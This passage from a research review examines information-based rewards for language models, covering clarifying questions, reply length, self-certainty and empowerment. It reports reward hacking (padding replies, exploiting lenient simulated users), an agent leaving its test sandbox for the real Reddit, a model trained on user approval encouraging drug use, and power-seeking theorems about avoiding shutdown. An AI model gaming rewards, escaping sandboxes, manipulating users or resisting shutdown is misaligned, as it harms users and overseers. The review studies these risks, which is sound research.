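Rewarding good questions doesn't teach a model when to ask. Deng and colleagues address this by giving a reward of zero when the model asks nothing. A useless question tends to get slightly less than zero because the extra text makes the instruction harder to predict. Training reduced the clarifier's average from 4.2 questions per task to 1.3.

In CIGAsk, the gain doesn't score conversations in which the model never asks a question. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus or penalty based on a label for whether each query is ambiguous. The model gets +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, −0.3 for failing to ask about one, −0.3 for asking about a clear query, and 0 for not asking about a clear one. The final answer earns a separate reward.

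They tested the parts separately on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1.

| Training | F1, all queries | F1 after asking | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Gain only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
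| Bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The information reward mostly made questions more useful, while the bonus made them more frequent. Without the bonus, some of the "questions" only restated the query, and in others the model wrote the user's reply itself instead of giving the user a turn. The information reward mattered more for a smaller model. With only the bonus, it learned to ask about as often, but its answers after asking were almost always wrong.

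The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear queries (last column). Because only about 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, most of its questions would go to users who had already been clear. Out of 100 queries, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The result depends on the starting model. The same training on Google's Gemma 9B gave a similar F1, 0.774, but that model asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous queries and only 3% of clear ones.

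Zhang and colleagues make every turn cost something. Each question's reward has two parts:

α × min(facts recovered, cap) + average over later paths of (coverage of the final answer − λ × number of turns)

Coverage is also an F1 score, computed over facts. It is high when the answer accounts for what the user wanted and adds no unsupported assumptions. The second part depends on what follows the question, so a question can earn credit for leading to a good answer even if it recovers only one fact. A question that recovers nothing loses λ compared with the average path from that point.

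The cap stops one broad question from dominating training, but it can also reward the model for splitting that question in two. If the cap is two and a user has left out four facts, one question that recovers all four earns 2α, while two questions that recover two facts each earn 4α in total. The model therefore gains from splitting the question whenever 2α is more than the penalty for an extra turn, although the user would probably prefer the single question.

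The trained model, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, asked a question first for 88% to 91% of vague requests and only 5% of complete ones. The original model didn't make this distinction when simply told to ask when necessary, asking first for about 38% to 47% of vague requests and 43% of complete ones.

### How much did the questions help?

| Method and test | Before | After | Number of questions |
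|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues: customer-service tasks completed | 15.4% with no questions | 17.8% | 1.3 per task on average |
| CIGAsk: F1 on financial questions | 0.581 after imitation alone | 0.795 | At most 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues: coverage for the vaguest requests | 0.38 | 0.67 | At most 10 turns, with 0.87 facts recovered per question |

The customer-service gain is small in absolute terms, about two more of the 115 shop tasks and one or two more of the 50 airline tasks. But even with the whole instruction at the start, the agent succeeded on only 18.0% of tasks, so missing information did not cause most of its failures. Across five agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved most, from 33.3% to 39.7%, but it did almost as well with an untrained clarifier several times larger, at 39.6%. The trained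 clarifier's advantage there was that it asked fewer questions, 0.7 per task instead of 2.7.

Deng and colleagues also replaced the information reward with another language model's judgement of which questions were best. This worked equally well on tasks in the shop, where the clarifier had trained, but success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the information reward. In another test, they rewarded the probability of the true instruction after the reply, without subtracting its probability before the question, and average success fell to 12.8%. But training compares questions asked at the same point in the same conversation, so the subtraction changes every score by the same amount and doesn't affect which one scores higher. The drop may therefore reflect a difference in how the two versions scored silence, or chance variation between runs.

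A question's timing matters as well as its wording. One airline customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have been a limit on the price of the upgrade or of the whole trip. The clarifier asked which, but the agent had already bought the upgrade, because the clarifier acts only after a tool call.

Some of the gain in coverage must also come from a change in how the model answers, whether or not it asks anything. On complete requests, where the trained model almost never asked a question, coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.74, about as much as on requests where only the goal was vague (0.49 to 0.64). The rise of 0.29 on the vaguest requests is stronger evidence that the questions helped.

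Removing the reward for recovering facts lowered coverage in that group only from 0.67 to 0.66, so that reward was not the main cause either. Removing the look-ahead part lowered coverage to 0.60. A model trained only to imitate the best conversations, with no comparison between questions, already reached 0.63. A stronger model that could see the missing facts had written all the candidate questions, so the trained model had good examples to learn from.

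The habit carried over only partly to other tasks. On MultiWOZ, a set of simulated booking conversations, the success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7%. But on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, the model asked about only 16% of the ambiguous ones.

### Simulated users decide which questions are good

All of these methods used simulated users for training, and the way a simulated user replies can change what the model learns. Deng and colleagues first used a cooperative simulated user, which revealed the next part of its instruction whenever the clarifier asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The clarifier soon asked little else and earned high rewards. Grounding the reward in the customer's true instruction didn't prevent this, because the simulated user's replies did reveal true information.

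They fixed this with a stricter simulated user that answers vague questions with "No, that's all." The simulated users in the other two clarification methods also withhold information when asked vague questions. This teaches a model to ask specific questions, but it may make the questions too specific. A real person asked "What matters most to you here?" might mention something the model would never have asked about. An open question is sometimes the only way to find out what is missing, and training with these simulated users never rewards one.

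A different problem is that a model can learn to ask fewer questions when its user answers unreliably. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulated user, F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.677, and the model being trained asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. The Qwen model's reply matched the intended answer in only one of eight conversations checked. Asked which expense it meant, for example, it said research and development instead of administrative costs. A good question gets little or no reward when the reply is wrong. Real users also misremember and misunderstand, but a 7-billion-parameter simulated user was reliable enough to give almost the same results as GPT-4o.

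Training also requires knowing what the questions are meant to uncover, whether that is the student's type, the customer's instruction, the correct answer or the missing facts. Zhang and colleagues come closest to real conditions because they take their missing facts from requests that people actually wrote. But they kept only about 5% of the requests they collected, partly because they needed detailed ones. In one of their examples, a user types "Palo Alto Japanese food" but doesn't mention wanting a private room for a business dinner at about $120 per person. A real person who types those words may have no budget in mind and just want a list of restaurants.

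The human check has the same weakness. Two people judged that at least 96% of the vague requests called for a question, but they could see the complete version of each request and knew what was missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users never change the subject or refuse to elaborate, and that real preferences can form during a conversation. The researchers expect the measured gains to be an upper limit.

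### Personal facts can be the best-paid answers

Information gain is largest for facts that are hard to guess. Learning whether a customer wants leather or synthetic shoes gives at most 1 bit. Learning a random seven-digit gift-card number gives about 23 bits, because there are ten million possibilities. Deng and colleagues removed descriptions of personality from the customers' instructions before scoring, but deliberately kept names, addresses and identification numbers. It was reasonable to ask for the gift-card number because the exchange required it, but the reward would have been just as high if the shop had already had the number on file.

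Grounding the reward doesn't discourage intrusive questions, since a grounded reward is highest when the personal fact is true. It matters more what the reward measures information about. CIGAsk rewards a fact only as far as it helps predict the correct answer, so a user's address adds no reward if the question is about a company's accounts. Counting facts, as Zhang and colleagues do, at least gives a card number no more reward than a favourite cuisine. Rewards for learning a user's type, like those in CURIO, could encourage more intrusion if a developer defined the types by health or income. The model might then infer such traits from casual remarks without asking about them.

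Some requests do require the user to share sensitive information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample conversations, a user wants to compare drugs, and the model asks about the symptom and who will take the medicine, as a pharmacist would. In another, a user wants stock tips for the following Monday, and the model's third question is whether they are a private investor. That question seems less necessary for the general advice that follows.

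Zhang and colleagues warn that training a model to ask for missing information could also lead it to collect more personal data than a task needs. They argue that their reward limits this by crediting only facts that the final answer requires, but it actually credits any missing detail that the original user had mentioned, whether or not the answer requires it. They recommend restricting what a deployed model may ask for, auditing questions on sensitive subjects, and giving users a clear way to decline. A developer could also subtract a penalty for each sensitive question during training, like the one already subtracted for each turn. None of these experiments included such a penalty or measured how much unnecessary personal information the models collected.

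## Do information rewards make reasoning and answers longer?

Whether an information reward favours longer text depends on how it is added up. If each token or turn is scored separately, the total can keep growing with the text, while a single score for the whole reply may have a fixed maximum. Some question-asking methods subtract a penalty for every turn, on the assumption that the model would otherwise ask too many questions.

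### A ceiling per reply or per token

UpSkill gives the model one of N equally likely labels, so a reply can reveal at most log₂ N bits about its label. With five labels, that is 2.32 bits. The exact score for a whole reply respects this limit:

log [ p(reply under its label) / average of p(reply) over all labels ]

The average includes the reply's own label with a weight of 1/N, so the ratio can't exceed N. Shah and colleagues instead take the average separately at each token and add up the results. Each token's ratio can then reach N, which raises the maximum from log₂ N bits to log₂ N times the number of tokens. For a 100-token reply with N = 5, the maximum is 232 bits instead of 2.3.

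The gap arises because the per-token version ignores the information in earlier tokens. Suppose a reply contains several distinctive tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reply's own label and 0.1 under each of the other four.

| Distinctive tokens | Score for the whole reply | Sum of per-token scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 bits | 1.47 bits |
| 2 | 2.11 bits | 2.95 bits |
| 3 | 2.28 bits | 4.42 bits |
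| 10 | 2.32 bits | 14.74 bits |

A reader can be almost sure of the label by the third token, so further hints add little to the exact score, but the per-token sum still counts each one in full. Shah and colleagues describe the sum's average as an estimate of the mutual information between label and reply, but it tends to be too high for replies longer than one token.

It is unclear whether this made replies longer, because Shah and colleagues capped them at 1,024 tokens and did not report average lengths. The pressure may also have been weaker than the published formula implies. The highest average score in their training logs, 8.05 for Qwen, is probably the information reward multiplied by its weight of 5 in that run, since 8.05 is 5 × ln 5. The unweighted score would then be ln 5, or 1.61, which is the whole-reply ceiling. (The logs also give 8.05 for a run with a weight of 1, but the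 two runs have identical accuracy, so that row may be a copying error.) If this reading is right, the code capped the score or computed it differently from the formula. Shah and colleagues did set an explicit cap in the arithmetic puzzle.

The other signs that information rewards lengthen output are ambiguous. One of Llama's five strategies produced very long explanations, but length may have been what distinguished it from the other four. The small R1-distilled model repeated phrases endlessly, but some of its runs without the information reward had similar problems.

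### Restating the prompt

A reward for prompt–reply information has a different ceiling, the entropy of the prompt. If the prompt is one of 1,024 equally likely questions, no reply can score more than 10 bits. A reply that would let a reader narrow the question down to four candidates scores 8 bits. Copying the question at the start of the reply adds the other 2 bits, regardless of what follows. A second copy adds nothing, so this reward favours somewhat longer replies but not endless ones. It also discourages very short answers, because just "Yes" could answer many questions and reveals little about which one the user asked.

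The closest evidence comes from SAMI, whose replies sometimes echoed the wording of their principles. Its replies grew longer in one experiment but shorter in another, where the principles included brevity, so the content of the principles mattered more than any general tendency towards longer replies. UpSkill's two sample solutions to the laundry problem both start by copying out the whole problem, but this can't be due to the information reward, because a habit that appears under both labels doesn't help to tell them apart.

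MIPO probably does less to encourage restating the prompt. Its rejected replies often answer a completely different question, so the topic alone is usually enough to distinguish them from the chosen replies. Once the model separates the two easily, DPO's loss is close to zero, and restating the prompt would barely lower it.

Measuring information with the prompt held fixed removes the incentive to repeat the prompt. *POPI* (2025) trains one model to summarise a user's preferences for another model that writes the reply. The reward counts only information about preferences that the prompt doesn't already supply, so copying the prompt into the summary doesn't increase the reward. MIPO's personalised version also holds the question fixed, but it could still reward a reply for repeating the user's description.

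### Reasoning that makes the right text likelier

Another group of rewards pays for reasoning that helps a model predict a piece of text it did not write. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used such a reward during pretraining, the stage before post-training in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. At a random point in a document, the model writes a thought and then predicts the next token. The thought earns

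log p(next token given text so far and thought) − log p̄(next token given text so far)

where p̄ comes from a running average of the model's own weights and sees no thought. If the thought raises the next token's probability from 20% to 60%, it earns 1.58 bits. The most it could earn is 2.32 bits, for reaching 100%, whether it is ten tokens long or a thousand.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose a slowly moving average as the baseline because they expected a frozen one to fall too far behind the model and one with no lag to allow degenerate strategies. But RLP compares several thoughts about the same token and subtracts their average reward from each reward. The thoughts share the same baseline, so it cancels out, and training reinforces thoughts based only on how likely the true next token is after each one.

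Training on a billion tokens with RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the ordinarily pretrained model scored 39.9%. RLP needs more computation per token, but in a separate comparison where both methods used the same amount of computation, RLP still scored higher, at 43.4% compared with 38.0%.

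A 12-billion-parameter model improved even more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 54% to 79% after RLP on only 250 million tokens. That is very little text for learning so many facts, so the model probably got better at using what it already knew. Post-training without RLP raised its MMLU score to 74%.

Longer thoughts clearly helped, up to a point. Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied the maximum length for the Qwen model, which scored 34.0% before training:

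| Maximum length of thought | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.5% |
| 512 tokens | 24.7% |
| 1,024 tokens | 38.9% |
| 2,048 tokens | 42.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 42.2% |

With the two tightest limits, the model did worse than before training, perhaps because it reached the limit before finishing its reasoning. Doubling the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens brought almost no improvement. The model may have used fewer tokens than these limits allowed, and its instructions were to think "briefly". The results suggest that any lengthening under this reward would come from reasoning that is useful for prediction, since the formula doesn't reward length itself.

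*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares similar rewards in post-training, where the target is a complete reference answer. The log-probability of that answer was the only reward that worked well in every setting, including long answers that no program can check. On those, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning. Rewarding the probability itself failed because the probability of any particular long answer is close to zero. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Raising each token's probability to 0.91 leaves the answer's probability tiny but increases its log-probability by 3.2 bits.

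### Paying search agents by the turn

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, applied the same idea to agents that search the web over several turns. Their method, IGPO, gives each search turn a reward of

average log p(correct answer) after the turn − average log p(correct answer) before it

The average is over the tokens of the correct answer, so a longer correct answer doesn't by itself increase the reward. The last turn receives a score for its answer's word overlap with the correct one, or a penalty if its format is invalid.

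These gains telescope, like the change-in-accuracy rewards for learning about a student, so an extra search that changes nothing earns nothing.

However, before training on the gains, IGPO subtracts the mean of all the search gains for that question from each one and divides by their standard deviation, so the middle terms no longer cancel. Suppose one agent gains 2 bits from its only search, while another gains 2 bits from its first search and nothing from a second. Their raw totals are the same. But the mean of the three gains is 1.33, and after rescaling, the first agent's total is +0.71 and the second's is −0.71, because the useless search now lowers its total.

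The sign flips if searching usually makes the correct answer less likely. With gains of −2, −2 and 0, the useless search looks better than average, and the agent that made it comes out ahead. IGPO therefore discourages idle searches when searching mostly helps but can encourage them when it mostly misleads, for example early in training. (These totals leave out the discount that IGPO applies to later turns.)

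Wang, Dai and colleagues found that IGPO gave more accurate answers than strong alternatives, including rewards for the final answer alone, and learned more from the same data, especially with smaller models. Part of the reason is that when every attempt in a group ends in a wrong answer, the model can't learn from the final scores, but IGPO can still distinguish the attempts by how much their searches helped.

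*CIGPO* (2026) describes a similar reward for agents that read evidence in several steps, but calculates it with a frozen reference model so that the reward doesn't drift as the agent changes. The raw gains telescope, so reading more evidence increases their total only if it makes the correct answer more likely.

*TIPS* describes a version that uses potential-based shaping, so the turn rewards don't change which policy is best. A separate teacher model estimates how likely the correct answer is. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of exactly correct answers was 11.8% higher in relative terms than with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

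Other turn rewards don't telescope. *InfoPO*, a 2026 method for agents that shares its name with the preference-learning method mentioned earlier, rewards a turn for how much the resulting feedback changes the agent's next action. The score compares the probability of that action with and without the feedback. On average, it equals the mutual information between feedback and action, which is never negative, so each further turn can add to the total. Five turns that each score 1 bit earn 5 bits, even if the agent ends up where it started. InfoPO also rewards completing the task, which limits the benefit of turns that make no progress.

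### Certainty rewards: padding and clipped answers

Unlike the rewards for reasoning and searching, which all depend on a true answer or a real text, certainty rewards score only the model's confidence in what it writes. Whether they favour long or short replies depends on how they combine the model's confidence in individual tokens. Suppose a model would write ten tokens, each with a probability of 80%, but could instead stop after five or add ten tokens of predictable filler.

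| Reply | Product of token probabilities | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| First five tokens only | 0.33 | −0.32 bits |
| All ten tokens | 0.11 | −0.32 bits |
| Ten tokens plus ten of filler at 99% | 0.10 | −0.17 bits |

A reward equal to the product of the token probabilities encourages the model to stop early, because each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. If the reward is the average instead, the model can raise it by adding filler tokens that are easy to predict.

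Information rewards can make answers longer or shorter. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, tuning the settings separately for each. The product reward led to very short, confident answers. Two rewards based on averages, one of log-probability and one of entropy, led the model to pad its answers with repeated text. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that using the average log-probability would probably fix the overly short answers, but that reward was one of the two that led to repetition.

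Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses a different average as its reward, called self-certainty. This is the KL divergence of a uniform distribution from the model's predictions at each token, averaged over the reply. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, predictions of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.62 bits, while 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 2.99 bits.

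| 3-billion-parameter Qwen model | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Reward for correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward for the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Models were trained on the same mathematics problems with a reward for self-certainty, for correct answers, or for the most common answer. Self-certainty gave slightly worse results than the other two on mathematics but much better results on programming. It also made replies considerably longer than rewarding correct answers did, while rewarding the most common answer barely lengthened them. The extra text wasn't necessary for mathematics, since the model did at least as well without it. It may have helped with code, because the model began to reason in ordinary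 language before writing its program. In another test, it did this even though its instructions told it to put its reasoning inside a structured block.

A smaller Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, instead gave shorter replies after training. Before training, it had filled its replies with repetitive nonsense, so they got shorter as it learned to answer at all.

Zhao and colleagues also found a clear case of padding. When they scored replies with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to add a second, already solved problem to its replies, because this easy text raised the average certainty. Replies suddenly became much longer, and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model, possibly because a changing scorer grows more confident about the model's usual answers during training, so the reward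 rises without filler.

Training can still fail eventually when the scorer changes. He, Zuo and colleagues tuned several settings for each reward and found that nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. Models trained with self-certainty or majority voting, which rewards agreement with the most common answer, declined most slowly. Even with the most stable settings they found, training failed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

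Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote can make it overconfident without changing how much it writes. Suppose its most common answer appears 60% of the time. With β at 1, the best policy for this reward gives that answer 80% of the time, and repeating the process raises it to 92%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In a related experiment, He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether or not it was correct.

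The effect on other problems was less predictable. Training on any one of six problems where the model's most confident attempts were mostly wrong still led it to correctly answer two problems it hadn't trained on. He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that the training generally makes a model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often, which helps wherever that answer is correct. They also found that small training sets avoided the collapse.

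### Which features control length?

The evidence doesn't support attributing longer answers to a scorer that changes during training. MIPO and CIGAsk, the method for clarifying questions, worked better with frozen scorers, but freezing the scorer led Zhao and colleagues' model to pad its answers. The results differ because CIGAsk scores the probability of a correct answer that the model can't replace with an easier one, while self-certainty scores whatever the model writes. A model rewarded for self-certainty can therefore raise its score by adding text that is easy to predict.

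How a scorer enters the training calculation may matter more than whether it is frozen. IGPO and *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on it, compute rewards from the probabilities of the model being trained, but treat each reward as a fixed number. Training can then make high-scoring text more likely but can't directly adjust the model's probabilities to inflate the score. Zhao and colleagues treat self-certainty the same way. When they optimised it directly, the model exploited the reward and its performance collapsed.

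When a reward adds up over turns, a developer can limit how many turns count. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to identify something by asking questions. Each simulated run contains several questions, but only the first earns a reward for expected information gain. The later ones affect only a separate reward for guessing correctly. Scaling factors keep both rewards the same size however many questions they cover, so a longer run doesn't earn more by default. Zhang and colleagues instead penalize each turn, which also discourages useful questions if the penalty is too large.

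Some pressure towards longer replies comes from the training algorithm, whatever the reward measures. RLP, IGPO and Intuitor all divide a reply's effect on the model by its number of tokens. If a reply scores 1 point below its group's average, each token receives a push of −0.01 when the reply has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. Long failures are therefore discouraged less per token than short ones, and short successes are encouraged more per token than long ones. This can lengthen a model's replies on problems it usually gets wrong. It can't explain all of Intuitor's growth, though, because training with the same algorithm and settings but rewarding the most common answer hardly changed the length.

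## Would a model rewarded for its own empowerment seek influence over users?

A reward for self-empowerment could do more harm than padding, because the user is part of a chatbot's environment. If the later state in the formula includes what the user says or does next, the model gets more reward when its words determine the user's behaviour. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on this reward, so the evidence comes from the formula itself, from agents in games, and from language models trained in other ways.

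### Why dependence pays

Suppose an assistant suggests option A or option B equally often, and the later state is the user's choice. If the user follows the suggestion 90% of the time, the model's empowerment is 0.53 bits. It drops to zero if she decides independently of the suggestion, even if she chooses well.

| How often the user follows the suggestion | Reward |
|---|---|
| 50% (no influence) | 0 bits |
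| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

The reward grows faster as the user defers more. Raising the share of suggestions the user follows from 50% to 75% adds 0.19 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.47. A given increase in deference therefore adds the most reward when the user already does nearly everything the model suggests.

A model rewarded for its own empowerment would receive more reward for giving users complete scripts than for making recommendations. When it recommends one of two options, it receives at most 1 bit. If it picks one of 1,024 equally likely messages for a user to send to a friend, and she sends it word for word, it receives 10 bits. It would receive less for helping her find her own words, because the message would then depend partly on her.

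But the model could also earn the same 10 bits by doing something merely silly, such as asking the user to type back a code word chosen at random from a list of 1,024. The kind of influence a model would learn depends on which of the user's actions count toward the reward and on what users are willing to do.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

Good advice changes what people do, so influence alone isn't a sign of harm. Suppose option A suits half of users, option B suits the other half, and everyone follows the assistant's advice 90% of the time.

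| What the assistant suggests | Reward | Reward with the user's needs held fixed | Users who choose what suits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option that suits the user | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 90% |
| Either option, at random | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 50% |
| The option that doesn't suit the user | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 10% |

If the calculation leaves out the user's needs, the best and worst assistants get the same reward. When the conversation has already made clear which option suits the user, effective empowerment is calculated with those needs held fixed. The good assistant then gets no reward, because its suggestion is entirely predictable and can't add information about what the user will choose. Only the random assistant gets a reward, so training on effective empowerment could discourage consistently good advice.

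Full empowerment also counts influence that the model doesn't use, so a model could earn this reward by gaining the user's trust and then giving only good advice. But the user would have to be equally ready to follow bad advice. If she accepted every good suggestion and rejected every bad one, she would always end up with the same option, and the model's empowerment over her choice would be zero.

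The formula leaves out information that a developer needs to tell teaching from manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, proposes that a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince her that the area is scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position. An assistant that taught her about the endangered species living there might change her decision just as much without misleading, pressuring or misrepresenting her. Losing a skill doesn't always count as disempowerment either. Someone who can no longer navigate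 by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by these criteria.

A developer could check a user's beliefs against the facts, but checking values is harder because it would require asking people what matters to them before the conversation and whether they still stand by their decision some time later. A developer could also include some bad suggestions in a simulation. A user who has learned something should reject more of them than a dependent user, who would follow bad suggestions as well as good ones.

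People can follow advice without benefiting from it. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI but their well-being did not improve. The simulated teacher that pushed every student towards hands-on activities had influence of this kind. Users who can't judge the advice can't protect themselves by ignoring useless messages, as listeners in the social-influence games could.

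### Game agents paid for their own empowerment

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents to increase their own empowerment in games, using two policies. One learns skills from random labels, much as DIAYN does, and how well a classifier recognises those skills gives a lower bound on empowerment at the starting point. The other policy receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to go where the skills have the most effect.

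In Crafter, a survival game similar to a simple Minecraft, an agent trained with this method gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools, and avoided or killed zombies. Early in training, it also built shelters out of plants and tables. It unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per attempt, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of intrinsic exploration. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

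The researchers' definition of the later state determined what the agent tried to control. In Crafter, they counted only the agent's inventory. If they had included its health, the agent could have earned a reward for being able to lower its health at will. In another test, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. When the later state included the ant's body, the ant went to the middle of the arena and could earn its reward without touching the ball. When only the ball's position counted, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions.

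If the later state were a user's replies, a language model might learn to treat the user as the ant treated the ball. But no people took part in these experiments, and a person, unlike a ball, can argue or leave. With one version of the method, some agents with many joints to control also found an easier way to score. They learned tiny movements that the classifier could recognise but that achieved nothing, much like the code word.

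UpSkill's label reward is similar, but its outcome is the model's own text, so it offers no reward for changing what a reader does.

### What the power-seeking theorems add

The Crafter agent's habits of staying alive and collecting resources resemble behaviour that some safety researchers expect from capable agents with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

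POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards under R, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. If it can move immediately to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three such states, its power is 3/4.

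The theorems rest on a symmetry argument. For example, an agent might face a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to two. A high, a medium and a low reward can be assigned to the three final states in six ways, and four of them put the high reward on the right. Whenever the left path is best, swapping its reward with that of a state on the right makes the right path best. The right path is therefore optimal for most, but not all, reward functions.

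Shutdown is like the left path, because it is a single state with no way out. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward will avoid shutdown if it could remain in any of several other states. In their *Pac-Man* example, staying alive is the better choice under most possible scoring rules, including many that look nothing like the real one.

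The proofs assume a finite, fully observable environment, an optimal agent, and options similar enough to swap, and they count every assignment of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues point out that trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose rewards at random, but they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. Even under ideal conditions, the move that leads to more power isn't always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but with random rewards the first is optimal only a third of the time.

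Critics dispute how much follows from the theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they are too weak to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for many goals but concedes that this often fails to predict behaviour, because in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the philosopher Gallow's argument that randomly chosen desires make some choices more likely but guarantee none.

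These objections mostly concern the step from an arbitrary goal to the pursuit of power. A reward for empowerment removes that step by making power the goal. At the fork, agents with arbitrary goals would go right in four cases out of six. An agent rewarded for empowerment would go right every time, because two reachable outcomes give it 1 bit of empowerment and a single outcome gives it none.

The theorems don't establish whether an agent that gains power would disempower users. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. An agent could also earn the reward through power over files or web pages if influence over users' behaviour didn't count towards it.

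### Measuring a language model's empowerment

Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, estimates the effective empowerment of language-model agents from records of what the agents did, without training them.

EELMA converts the text of each state and action into embeddings, then compares how well contrastive networks identify the later state with and without the action. If knowing the action helps a lot, the action probably influenced what followed.

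Embeddings help because the same situation can be described in many different ways. When Song and colleagues had a language model rephrase the descriptions of a grid world, a direct count of states and actions had a typical error of 0.30 bits, while EELMA's was 0.05 bits. EELMA was less accurate on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. In one comparison using reworded descriptions, its average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295 bits.

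Song and colleagues also tested four models on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more task reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the tasks there were hard due to reasoning about prices rather than navigation. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

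Some of the exceptions are reasons against using the measure as a reward. In about 41% of its attempts on the copy of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test environment for outside web pages, including the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment without helping with the task. In simulated customer service for a shop, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the measure counted the varied error messages as influence. A model rewarded for its estimated empowerment during training could learn either behaviour.

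The estimate was also high when an agent gained access to something new. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a separate page and use them to log in to a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.) This suggests that EELMA could help people monitor agents by flagging moments when they gain control, and that a reward based on it would encourage models to obtain credentials. It isn't evidence that the agent sought power, because the task required it to log in.

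Song and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so their results provide little evidence about influence over users. They call training on EELMA's estimate a promising direction for future work but warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage unsafe exploration. Ellis and colleagues did train a language model on empowerment, but they used the programmer's empowerment, not the model's.

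### Models trained on users' approval

Some language models have learned to influence users when trained on rewards other than empowerment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on approval from simulated users. The starting model had already been through safety training and behaved well in most cases. Each round of training updated the latest version of the model, making replies that earned a thumbs up more likely and those that earned a thumbs down less likely.

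| Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| User wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
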